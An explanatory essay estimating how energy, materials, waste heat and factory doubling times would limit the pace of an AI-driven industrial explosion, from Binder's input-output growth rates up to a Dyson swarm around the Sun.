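# How energy, materials and heat limit the speed at which advanced AI could rebuild the physical world

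## The question and the physics it rests on

If AI systems could do every job that people do, they could in principle run all of industry, including the industry that makes machines. How fast could they then build power plants, factories and more robots, and in the extreme case a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun? A mind that runs as software might speed up a thousandfold through better code and chips, and copying it takes seconds. Moving matter is slower, because steel has to be made from ore, ore has to be mined, and each step takes energy that existing machines must supply. The answer therefore depends on quantities that engineers and physicists can estimate today, some well and some badly: how long a set of factories needs to produce its own equivalent, how much energy it takes to make a solar panel, which metals run short, how quickly a hot object loses heat, and how much energy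 it takes to leave the Earth.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that cognitive ability rises ever faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They separate advances in software (algorithms, data, code) from advances in hardware (more and better chips). A company can put a system with a better algorithm to work on the next improvement almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software-driven explosion as a loop strong enough to sustain itself with no growth in computing hardware or in human researchers. Whether such a loop is possible is unsettled, and Chan and colleagues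 call the evidence on computing power as a bottleneck mixed. They also allow that even broadly superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains.

Physical production could have its own feedback loop, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call this an *industrial explosion* in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough. They picture machines spread over many factories, some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, which can together reproduce the whole system without any single robot having to copy itself. They expect this loop to start later than the intelligence explosion and run more slowly, partly because a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies right away, whereas a company that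 has perfected a humanoid robot still needs years to produce the first few million.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that most economists tend to forecast a few percentage points of extra growth from AI at best, while people closer to AI development imagine something much more radical. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the gap exists largely because economists with cautious forecasts usually deny that AI will be able to do all the cognitive work that people do. If he is right, the two groups are mostly answering different questions. The physical limits become relevant only if AI can do all that work, because as long as factories need people to staff them, the supply of workers limits growth long before heat or ore does.

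Nobody has yet built a factory that reproduces without human help, so much of the literature relies on *exploratory engineering*, which means working out what known physics permits, whether or not anyone can build it yet. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) uses this method to study the settlement of other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do under their own control whatever nature already does, and that machines can take over any task a person can perform. Under these assumptions, scale alone does not make a project impossible, and even a planet could be taken apart given time, energy and equipment that builds more equipment. But they acknowledge that showing such machines are compatible with physics is far easier than estimating when or how anyone could build them. They also allow "the next few millennia" for self-replicating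 machines and AI to arrive, so their argument supports feasibility but has little bearing on speed. Limits that follow from physics are more reliable, because they apply to superhuman engineers as much as to human ones.

### Forty-four doublings

Power, the rate at which an economy uses energy, is a convenient single measure of its physical size. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts (1.8 × 10¹³ watts). The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Davidson and Hadshar use a rounded figure of 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which includes the roughly 30% of incoming light that clouds, ice and air reflect back to space. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, almost none of which reaches any planet.

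The Sun's output is thus about 21 trillion times what humanity uses. Growing from 18 terawatts to the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings, since 40 doublings multiply a quantity by about a trillion and a little over four more multiply it by about 20. The first 13 doublings would bring human energy use up to all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

How long this takes depends on the *doubling time*, the time in which a growing stock doubles, which equals 0.69 divided by the yearly growth rate. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years. With a constant doubling time,

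time needed = doubling time × log₂(final power ÷ starting power).

Most of the debate concerns economic doubling times between two weeks and twenty years. An economy growing at an ordinary pace today doubles in twenty years. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double in one year. Davidson and Hadshar base their range for the fastest conceivable doubling time, which includes two weeks, on how quickly small animals breed.

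| Power to reach | Doublings from 18 TW | Doubling every 20 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight absorbed by the Earth | 13 | 260 years | 13 years | 6 months |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output | 34 | 680 years | 34 years | 16 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 880 years | 44 years | 20 months |

From the top row to the bottom, the project grows about three-billion-fold, but the time it takes little more than triples. That time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, and the number of doublings grows only with the logarithm of the project's size. Misjudging the efficiency of the collectors by a factor of ten therefore changes the count by about 3.3 doublings, whereas underestimating the doubling time tenfold turns 44 years into 440. The starting size also has little effect. A swarm that had to grow from a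 single gigawatt of equipment in space, with no further help from the Earth, would need about 58 doublings instead of 44, which adds 14 years at one doubling a year.

Steady doubling also leaves most of the building to the end. An economy ten doublings away from capturing all of the Sun's output captures about a thousandth of it, and it builds half of its collectors during the last doubling.

The table's weak point is that it assumes a constant doubling time. Over 44 doublings, an economy would have to change its ores, its power sources and, for most of the way, its location, and any of these changes could slow growth. Fixed delays are a particular problem when doubling times are short. Three years to open a mine is a small part of a 20-year doubling time, but an economy that doubles every two weeks would have to double 78 times before the mine opened, which is more than the whole project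 requires. So the fast columns hold only if every necessary step, including opening mines, speeds up along with the rest.

### Dyson's proposal of 1960

This kind of arithmetic is older than the interest in AI. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1960) used it in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a one-page report in *Science*, to tell astronomers where they might look for extraterrestrial technology. He took the solar system as a model and concluded that matter and energy would limit a technically advanced species there in the long run. He put human energy use at 10 terawatts, which he called a generous estimate, and the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. He estimated that population and industry could grow by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years at an average of 1% a year.

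Going from 10 terawatts to the Sun's whole output is an increase by a factor of 4 × 10¹³, forty times larger than the factor Dyson used. Correcting this adds about five doublings of 70 years each, but the total is still a little over 3,000 years. Retellings of the argument sometimes attach the 3,000 years to the wrong target. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, for instance, mistakes Dyson's figure for human energy use for the sunlight that the Earth receives, which is more than ten thousand times as much. At 1% growth a year, energy use would match the sunlight the Earth absorbs after about 900 years, and the Sun's whole output after a little over 3,000.

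Dyson proposed Jupiter as the source of material. He estimated that taking the planet apart and rearranging it would take about 10³⁷ joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would be two tonnes per square metre, in a layer two to three metres thick. Dyson thought this layer could be comfortably habitable and hold all the machinery for using the sunlight that fell on it. He concluded that a species should be expected to surround its star within a few thousand years of becoming industrial, but said he was not predicting this for humanity. He later called the whole idea "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

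If Dyson's estimate is right, taking Jupiter apart would require the Sun's entire output for 800 years, and better manufacturing could not shorten that time. Those 800 years fit easily into the schedule at 1% growth, but for an economy that doubles every year, collecting the energy would be by far the slowest part of the project. Dyson needed so much mass because he wanted somewhere for people to live. Collectors that only gather energy can be far thinner, so later proposals for a fast project start from a much smaller planet, Mercury.

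Dyson meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits, not the solid ball around the star that popular accounts often show. He said so within months, in a reply to letters about his paper, and called a rigid shell or ring "mechanically impossible", as Wright (2020) recounts in *Dyson Spheres*. Wright explains that the star exerts no net gravitational pull on a uniform shell around it, wherever the star sits inside, so nothing keeps the shell centred and a small push can set it drifting into the star. The star does pull on each piece of the shell, though, and the structure would buckle under the load.

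A *Dyson swarm* avoids both problems. It is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, each held up by its own orbital motion. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) points to a further advantage, which matters more for speed. A half-built shell is useless, but the first few collectors of a swarm already deliver power, and builders can use some of it to make more collectors. The swarm's growth is therefore itself an industrial explosion, and its doubling time determines when the swarm is finished.

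### How heat leaves

Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as *waste heat*. Friction turns a motor's work into heat, a computer's chips warm up as they run, and lamplight warms the walls it falls on. A little energy can be stored for a time in refined metal or a charged battery. Air and water move heat around on the Earth, but a planet as a whole, like a satellite, is surrounded by vacuum and can lose heat only by radiating it.

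The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate:

P = σ × A × T⁴

Here P is the radiated power in watts, A is the area of the surface in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero, so 0 °C is 273 K). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The law in this form describes an ideal black surface, and real surfaces radiate somewhat less.

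A black plate of one square metre, shaded from the Sun and radiating from one face at 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, sheds roughly 460 watts. If the machine behind the plate doubles its power, the owner can add a second square metre and stay at 300 K, or keep the one plate and let it warm up. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, the single plate warms by only 19%, to about 357 K (84 °C), which is manageable for many machines. After ten doublings, the same plate reaches about 1,700 K, close to the melting point of steel. Growth in power on a fixed area, such as the surface of the Earth, can continue for a few doublings with little trouble and then quite suddenly becomes impossible.

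The same formula gives the temperature of anything that encloses the Sun. A closed shell at the Earth's distance would have to radiate about 1,340 watts from every square metre of its outer surface, which requires a temperature of 393 K, hotter than boiling water. At twice that distance, the shell has four times the area and its temperature falls to about 278 K, within the 200 to 300 K that Dyson gave. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, mentions about 300 K for a shell at the Earth's distance, which is too cool for a closed shell. A lone flat collector at that distance stays cooler than a shell, at about 330 K, because it can radiate from both faces. But as a swarm fills up, each collector also absorbs heat from the others, and its temperature rises towards that of the shell.

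Turning sunlight into electricity does not change the total heat, because the electricity becomes heat wherever it is used. Unless a swarm sends energy out of the system in another form, such as radio waves, it must radiate away all the energy it consumes as heat, as *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains. Dyson's search relied on this waste heat, which would show in the infrared even if a civilisation hid its star's visible light. Carrigan looked for it in data from the IRAS satellite, which was sensitive enough to detect a complete sphere around any of about a million Sun-like stars, and found only a few ambiguous candidates. This is weak evidence about whether such spheres are feasible, because nobody knows how many of those stars ever had a civilisation that could have tried to build one.

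Getting rid of heat also takes material, because radiators have mass. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases waste heat at T₂ can convert at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the energy into work. If the source is the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, radiators at 300 K limit this fraction to 95%. Cooling them to 150 K raises the limit to 97% but requires sixteen times the radiator area per watt of waste heat. Builders short of material or time would have good reason to run their machines hot and keep the radiators small.

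## How fast automated factories could reproduce with today's methods

The best evidence about doubling times comes from existing factories. Their machines could reproduce far faster than today's economy grows. They do not, partly because people in the United States consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, as Binder points out. The supply of workers is also limited. If robots could do the work, an economy could produce workers as well as machines, and its owners would have good reason to invest most of the output in further growth.

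### A steel mill and a machine works

The *Von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if its owners reinvest all its output. It takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. The calculation starts from a list of what each industry uses up to make a unit of its product, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel. It also needs to know what equipment and buildings each industry must own to produce at a given pace, and how much of these wears out each year. Everything the economy makes then has a place in one equation:

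output = goods used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

The last term is new equipment. The Von Neumann rate is the largest g for which the equation can hold in every industry at once.

An invented economy that makes only steel and machines shows how this works. Ore and labour are free. One machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. One machine in a machine factory makes 1.5 new machines a year, each containing 10 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

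Suppose the owners put 60 of their 100 machines in the mill and 40 in the works. The mill makes 600 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 60 machines the works can build. Ten of those replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 50 machines a year for every 100, or 0.5 a year, and doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 years. After one year the owners have about 165 machines rather than 150, because the new machines start producing too. Any other division is slower. With 80 machines in the mill and 20 in the works, the mill makes 800 tonnes of steel but the works can use only 300, and the net gain falls to 20 machines a year.

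Adding up the equipment needed to build one new machine gives the same answer. To build one machine a year, the economy needs two-thirds of a machine at the works and one machine at the mill, or 1.67 machines in total. Each machine therefore produces 1 ÷ 1.67 = 0.6 new machines a year, and subtracting 0.1 for wear leaves 0.5.

The same method can include the labour that the earlier estimate treated as free. Suppose every machine needs a robot to run it, and that each robot takes a fifth as much steel and machine time to build as a machine does and wears out equally fast. The economy must then build the equivalent of 1.2 machines for each one it adds. Growth falls to 0.6 ÷ 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years. Most of the steel and machine time used for expansion still goes into building the machines.

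### The United States without workers

Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, also wrote *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In the first part, he does this calculation for the American economy.

Binder's main source is the US government's input-output tables, which record in dollars what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and Binder uses the 398 that appear both as industries and as products. He takes his figures for equipment and buildings, divided into about 60 types, from government accounts of fixed assets. These also give rates of wear, typically 10–20% a year for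 equipment and 2–4% for structures. Binder then adds the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private firms rely on, which raises the total stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

If labour is free and plants run as they do now, Binder finds a growth rate of 0.61 a year and a doubling time of 1.1 years. But most plants stand idle for much of the week, and running them longer would produce more from the same equipment, so he repeats the calculation for three higher levels of use. At "full production", plants keep all their machines running during the shifts they already staff. At the "emergency" level, they run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, stopping only for maintenance and tool changes. The highest level is a theoretical maximum at which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Binder expects a robot economy to end up somewhere between the last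 two.

Robots and computers then replace the free labour. A humanoid robot needs much the same parts as a car, and Binder assumes a price of $30,000 for the body. In his model, the robot does the work of about four full-time employees because it can work nearly around the clock. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, which covers the price of the body in six weeks.

For the computing needed to run the robot and do all office work, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight current AI chips performs about thirty times as many and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. The server can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, while people work only about 2,000, so it can do the work of about 130 people. He puts the payback time at about a week.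 Dividing $425,000 by the pay of 130 workers at $70,000 a year gives two and a half weeks, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in the last two columns.

| How plants run | Free labour | Central costs | Ten times the costs | Doubling, central costs | Doubling, ten times the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
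| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

The central estimate at the emergency level is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, which doubles capacity in ten and a half months. In the pessimistic case, where robots and computing cost ten times as much and plants run as they do now, doubling takes just over two years.

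These doubling times are much longer than the six weeks in which a robot repays its price, because robots are a small part of what a growing economy has to build. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up 19.5%, four times its share today, and machinery 17.1%, sixteen times its share today. Factories, machines and power lines limit growth here, much as the mill and the works did in the invented economy.

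This holds only while robots and computing stay reasonably cheap. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not significantly affect the growth rate, but his table shows a cut of about 40%. A factor of ten also doesn't cover the uncertainty about how much computing is needed to match the brain, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At current levels of use, the first tenfold increase in cost adds almost a year to the doubling time. If the doubling time kept rising with cost at the same rate, it would reach about eleven years when robots and computing cost a hundred times the central price. Such prices might not last, because the cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling quickly. But for the first few years after full automation, expensive computing could slow growth more than any shortage of steel.

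### Delays and consumption

Real factories have a *production lag*, a delay between committing energy or goods and getting working equipment from them. The invented economy has had no such lag so far. If its machines take a year to enter service, its growth rate falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

A lag matters more when everything else is growing fast, because resources tied up on a building site could have doubled elsewhere within a year. At a growth rate of g, goods committed T years in advance cost e^(gT) times as much as goods used at once, or almost five times as much if g is 0.8 and T is two years. This extra cost slows growth, and slower growth reduces the extra cost, so the economy settles at an intermediate rate. Binder finds that at the emergency level, a six-month lag for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.49, at which output would still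 double in 17 months.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build one in three to six months. The lag is only about half the building time, because workers install the last materials shortly before the opening. His summary assumes a lag of six months for buildings, based on a year of construction, and one month for equipment.

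Consumption lowers the rate further. How much people would choose to consume is a question for economics, and a standard formula, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, gives the growth rate they would prefer:

preferred growth rate = (Von Neumann rate − ρ) ÷ η

Here ρ measures how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The studies Binder cites put η between about 1 and 2. If ρ is close to zero, people reinvest almost everything when η is 1, but half when η is 2. Binder's published rates roughly fit an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 10% a year.

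The next table adds his assumptions one after another. The third row allows for dearer mining and for replacing fossil fuels.

| Assumptions so far | Rate, emergency | Doubling | Rate, 168 hours | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
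| Lags | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

Consumption has the largest effect by far, and it is the only item in the table that people could decide to change. Binder doubts that countries with rivals would keep consuming output they could reinvest for long. If two countries start out equal and can grow at 0.8 a year, one that reinvests everything will produce twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half. This is a reasonable argument about states that fear each other, but it is a claim about politics and much less certain than estimates of the equipment a steel mill needs.

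### Production methods designed for robots

Firms chose today's production methods to suit today's prices. Labour is expensive and borrowing is cheap, so they buy durable machines that save labour. Binder estimates that in a robot economy, labour would cost about 8% of current wages, and tying up capital would mean giving up the chance to double it within a year or so. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets the methods change, but only to techniques that firms use now or have used before.

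Binder is most confident about removing whatever exists only because people work there. Robots need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and office buildings account for the largest saving. At the emergency level and with central labour costs, this raises the maximum rate from 0.79 to 1.15 a year, which gives a doubling time of just over seven months. The 1.15 figure appears to leave out production lags. When Binder gives each industry its own lag, cut to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated and with no waiting for permits, the same change raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

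Lags reduce the gain because they matter more as growth speeds up. In the simplest case, capital would grow at a rate r if there were no delay, but each new item takes T years to enter service. The actual rate g is then the solution of

g = r × e^(−gT)

With a delay of three months, doubling r from 1 to 2 raises g from 0.82 to 1.41. With a delay of two years, the same doubling raises it only from 0.43 to 0.60. When construction delays are the main limit on growth, faster construction therefore helps much more than better machines.

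Other changes could add to the rate, with less certainty:

- *Better management.* In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant in the top tenth gets about 50% more out of its inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap, and attributes the rest to pricing, location and errors of measurement.
- *Less durable equipment.* If output doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years spends most of its life as a negligible part of the stock. It would be better to build something cheaper that wears out sooner.
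- *More labour and less machinery.* When robot labour is cheap, a factory can use more of it and make do with fewer specialised machines.

Together, these bring the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41. Binder also looks at historical data. The US government has published input-output tables since 1947, and the Von Neumann rate they imply has more than halved since then. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the amount of equipment needed per tonne of product. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much less capital, which is a good trade-off if cheap robots can do the work.

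He could compare 97 of the 398 products across the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and he used a computer to choose the cheapest method in them for each product.

| Methods, with lags cut to the fastest demonstrated times | Rate per year | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without equipment and services for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, less durable equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–7 months |
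| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without equipment and services for people | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and less durable equipment as well | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

Binder's own central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower end has much better support than the upper. Removing offices requires no guess about how materials behave, and he can compare the most similar goods by physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. But the estimates of how far builders could cut the cost of each kind of equipment came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements. He also extrapolates the effect of cheap labour from small changes in wages to a fall of more than 90%, and he has not recalculated how the new mix of methods would affect ore and fuel supplies.

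### Two quicker estimates

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar answer in 2025 with two much simpler calculations. The first compares what factories produce in a year with what their equipment and buildings are worth. They reason that if a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, the stock of such factories could double in about a year.

For American manufacturing in 2022 they give $2.6 billion of value from $5.4 billion of physical capital, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Both figures must be in trillions. The private equipment and structures in Binder's accounts, which come from the same bureau, add up to about $27 trillion, and manufacturing cannot be a five-thousandth of that. The slip does no harm to the estimate, because only the ratio matters. (Their summary table also prints the formulas for both estimates upside down, but the worked examples use them correctly.)

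Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years, but this ignores what the new factories produce in that time. With continuous reinvestment, the growth rate is 2.6 ÷ 5.4 = 0.48 a year, and doubling takes 1.4 years before any allowance for wear. Davidson and Hadshar then make qualitative adjustments. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods, and they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. They also think that putting very capable AI in charge of the equipment could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly one year or less.

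The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the usual productivity would earn $240,000, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But today's robot prices include only a rent for the factory, spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, factories have to be built that fast too, which makes this part of the cost about ten times higher. Rushing their construction would raise costs further. Davidson and Hadshar think these extra costs become small once the doubling time reaches about two years, so they raise the estimate to one or two years. They then halve it because they assume that half the cost of a robot is human mental work that AI could do, which again gives about a year or less.

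After rough corrections, the two estimates happen to agree, but the evidence behind those corrections is thin. Davidson and Hadshar reasonably put less weight on the robot estimate, because a robot's wage has little to do with how fast anyone can build a rolling mill. The factory estimate is more reliable, but it leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturing depends on, which only a full set of input-output tables includes. The two estimates use different data from each other, but they are not a fully independent check on Binder, since Davidson and Hadshar credit him and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory method. They do show that his result does not depend on a hidden detail of a 398-row matrix. Manufacturing produces about half the value of its equipment each year, so any calculation that removes the need for workers will give a doubling time of a year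 or two.

### How far to trust the rate

Growth in this model depends on tonnes and machines, but in principle it can be calculated from tables that record dollars. The invented economy would grow at 0.5 a year whatever the price of steel, because a higher price raises the recorded value of the steel made and the steel used in the same proportion. The dollar figures can mislead, however, when one row of the table covers many products. The row for machine tools, for example, averages simple drill presses and very precise grinding machines, and a growing economy might need far more of whichever is harder to make. A shortage of one specialised product, such as the equipment that prints the most advanced computer chips, would not show up in these averages. The data on capital are coarser still. Government statisticians report them for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gives every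 industry in a group the same ratio of capital to output.

The accounts may also make growth look too fast because they count equipment at its value after wear and ageing. A ten-year-old press may be worth a third of a new one and still stamp nearly as many parts. Dividing output by this lower value overstates how much new equipment produces per dollar, and in an economy that doubles every year, almost all equipment is new. The size of the error depends on how closely the recorded loss of value matches the real loss of output, which varies by type of equipment.

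Holding technology fixed has the opposite effect. Costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. Using data from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before growth became twice as fast. If that took three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubled once a year, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three would take eighteen months. They had no trustworthy data for robots, and the industries they looked at vary widely.

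The use of American data is less of a concern. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers distorted, the rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the American rate by this method. The comparison does not include China, the largest manufacturer. All these countries also import many of their goods, whereas Binder treats the American economy as closed, as if it made all its own equipment with American methods, and the comparison does not remove this problem.

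The posts have not been peer reviewed, and they contain some inconsistencies. For example, the third part gives a rate of 0.63 for a combination of lags that the first part gives as 0.66. Binder revised the first part in May 2026 after recalibrating the robot and computing sectors, which lowered his growth rates moderately. He says that he wrote the appendices, which contain the equations and most of the data work, with heavy help from Claude, and that they are less polished than the main text. Errors of this size would not change the conclusion, but a mistake in how he built the capital matrix could. So far, the main outside check on that matrix is the crude ratio of factory output to factory capital.

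A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The comment is fair because the Von Neumann rate is a ceiling for an economy that already has the right mix of industries and needs no human workers. Today's economy meets neither condition, and would need several years just to shift its output towards machinery and metals.

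Economists also raise the need for human workers as an objection. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, argue that "weak links" restrain explosive growth. In their model, an economy consists of many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so the tasks that are hard to automate hold back the rest. An input-output model already has weak links among goods, but it has no tasks that machines cannot do. For example, it cannot make machines without steel, however much electricity it has. Binder replies that a few such tasks would limit growth only later, because people who lost their jobs could move to the jobs that remained. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short again. This assumes that the displaced workers could learn those jobs and move to where they are. Even so, a factor of twenty is only a little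 over four doublings, about a third of the 13 that separate present energy use from all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

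## How long the present economy would take to reach that speed

The American economy makes too few machines and too little metal to grow at the Von Neumann rate. Replacing every worker with a robot would not change this, because hospitals and film studios staffed by robots still could not make turbines. Building the right mix of industries would take time. Binder estimates that after full automation, energy production would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

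### Why the first doubling is slow

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with a simplified case. Investors put a share s of each year's national output into a separate group of factories run by robots, and these factories reinvest everything they make. If r is the Von Neumann rate and k is the value of equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output, the robot factories produce as much as the whole existing economy after

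time = ln(1 + r × k ÷ s) ÷ r

About 13% of American output now goes into buildings and equipment, which Binder takes as a rough upper limit for s. At that level, total output doubles in about five years. If investors put in only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. The delay is about seven years because investing 130 times less puts the robot factories about seven doublings behind, and each doubling takes roughly a year.

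This case assumes that investors can always turn money into the right machines, but Binder's full model does not. It divides the economy into 71 sectors, each limited by its equipment and by supplies from other sectors that are growing at the same time. A computer then finds the fastest path for an imaginary planner who keeps consumption at today's level. Whether the planner ultimately wants electricity or shoes makes little difference, because over a long enough period the best plan is to build the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the final goal near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by detouring to a motorway.

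In this model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it is tiny today compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy takes longest, because energy production is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

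If plants run as they do now, utilities take 4.3 years to double their output the first time, 1.9 years the second and 1.5 years the third. If plants run day and night, the times are 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The first doubling takes more than two years even with full reinvestment, because the economy has to build machine factories and steel mills before it can build power stations in large numbers. By the third doubling, it has nearly the right mix of industries and grows almost as fast as these methods allow.

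Consumption and lags in production both lengthen these times. The next table shows how many years utilities would take to double and quadruple today's output, with plants running day and night.

| Share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that present consumption allows | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| Half | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
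| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

The "four years, then two" comes from the middle cell. Reinvesting more than about 70% brings almost no further gain, because the machine makers are already expanding as fast as they can. Scrapping existing assets would save a few months at most, even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large part of them. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of it is either in use or, like housing, of little value to a factory builder.

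The number of robots does not limit the economy's growth in this model. It passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

The four years begin only once AI can do every job and the necessary robots have been designed. Binder acknowledges that investors may hesitate at first and that early robot crews will still be learning to build, both of which would add time, but he notes that the economy may already have shifted towards machinery by then, which would save some. The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes a planner who knows years in advance how many turbines each region will need and never builds the wrong factory, whereas real investors have to guess.

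### Chips, transformers and building sites

Binder's averages could hide shortages of specialised products. The most disputed of these is advanced computer chips, which every robot and automated office would need. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. It sold only 44 of them in 2024, and customers order them a year or more ahead.

A commenter on the first part of Binder's series argued that the production of advanced chips was plausibly the main bottleneck, because doubling output every year with present technology could be hard, but thought it unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. A later comment suggested that the shortage might start only at the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chip production is a small fraction of all the equipment an economy needs, and that producers can compensate for long lead times by expanding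 chip production more. He added that he had not looked into this in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables.

An economy can afford far more chip factories than it needs if they are a small share of the total cost, but the machines will not arrive any sooner. When a shortage would begin depends on how much computing an automated worker requires. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They used the same central estimate of the human brain's computing power as Binder. On that estimate, the hardware of 2023 could have run the 20 million robots of Binder's fourth year with capacity to spare for office work, but not the hundreds of millions of his eighth. Chipmakers have added a great deal of capacity since.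 If a worker needs ten times as much computing, though, the 2023 hardware could run at most about 10 million. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to slow the later doublings than the first, unless AI needs far more computing than the central estimate.

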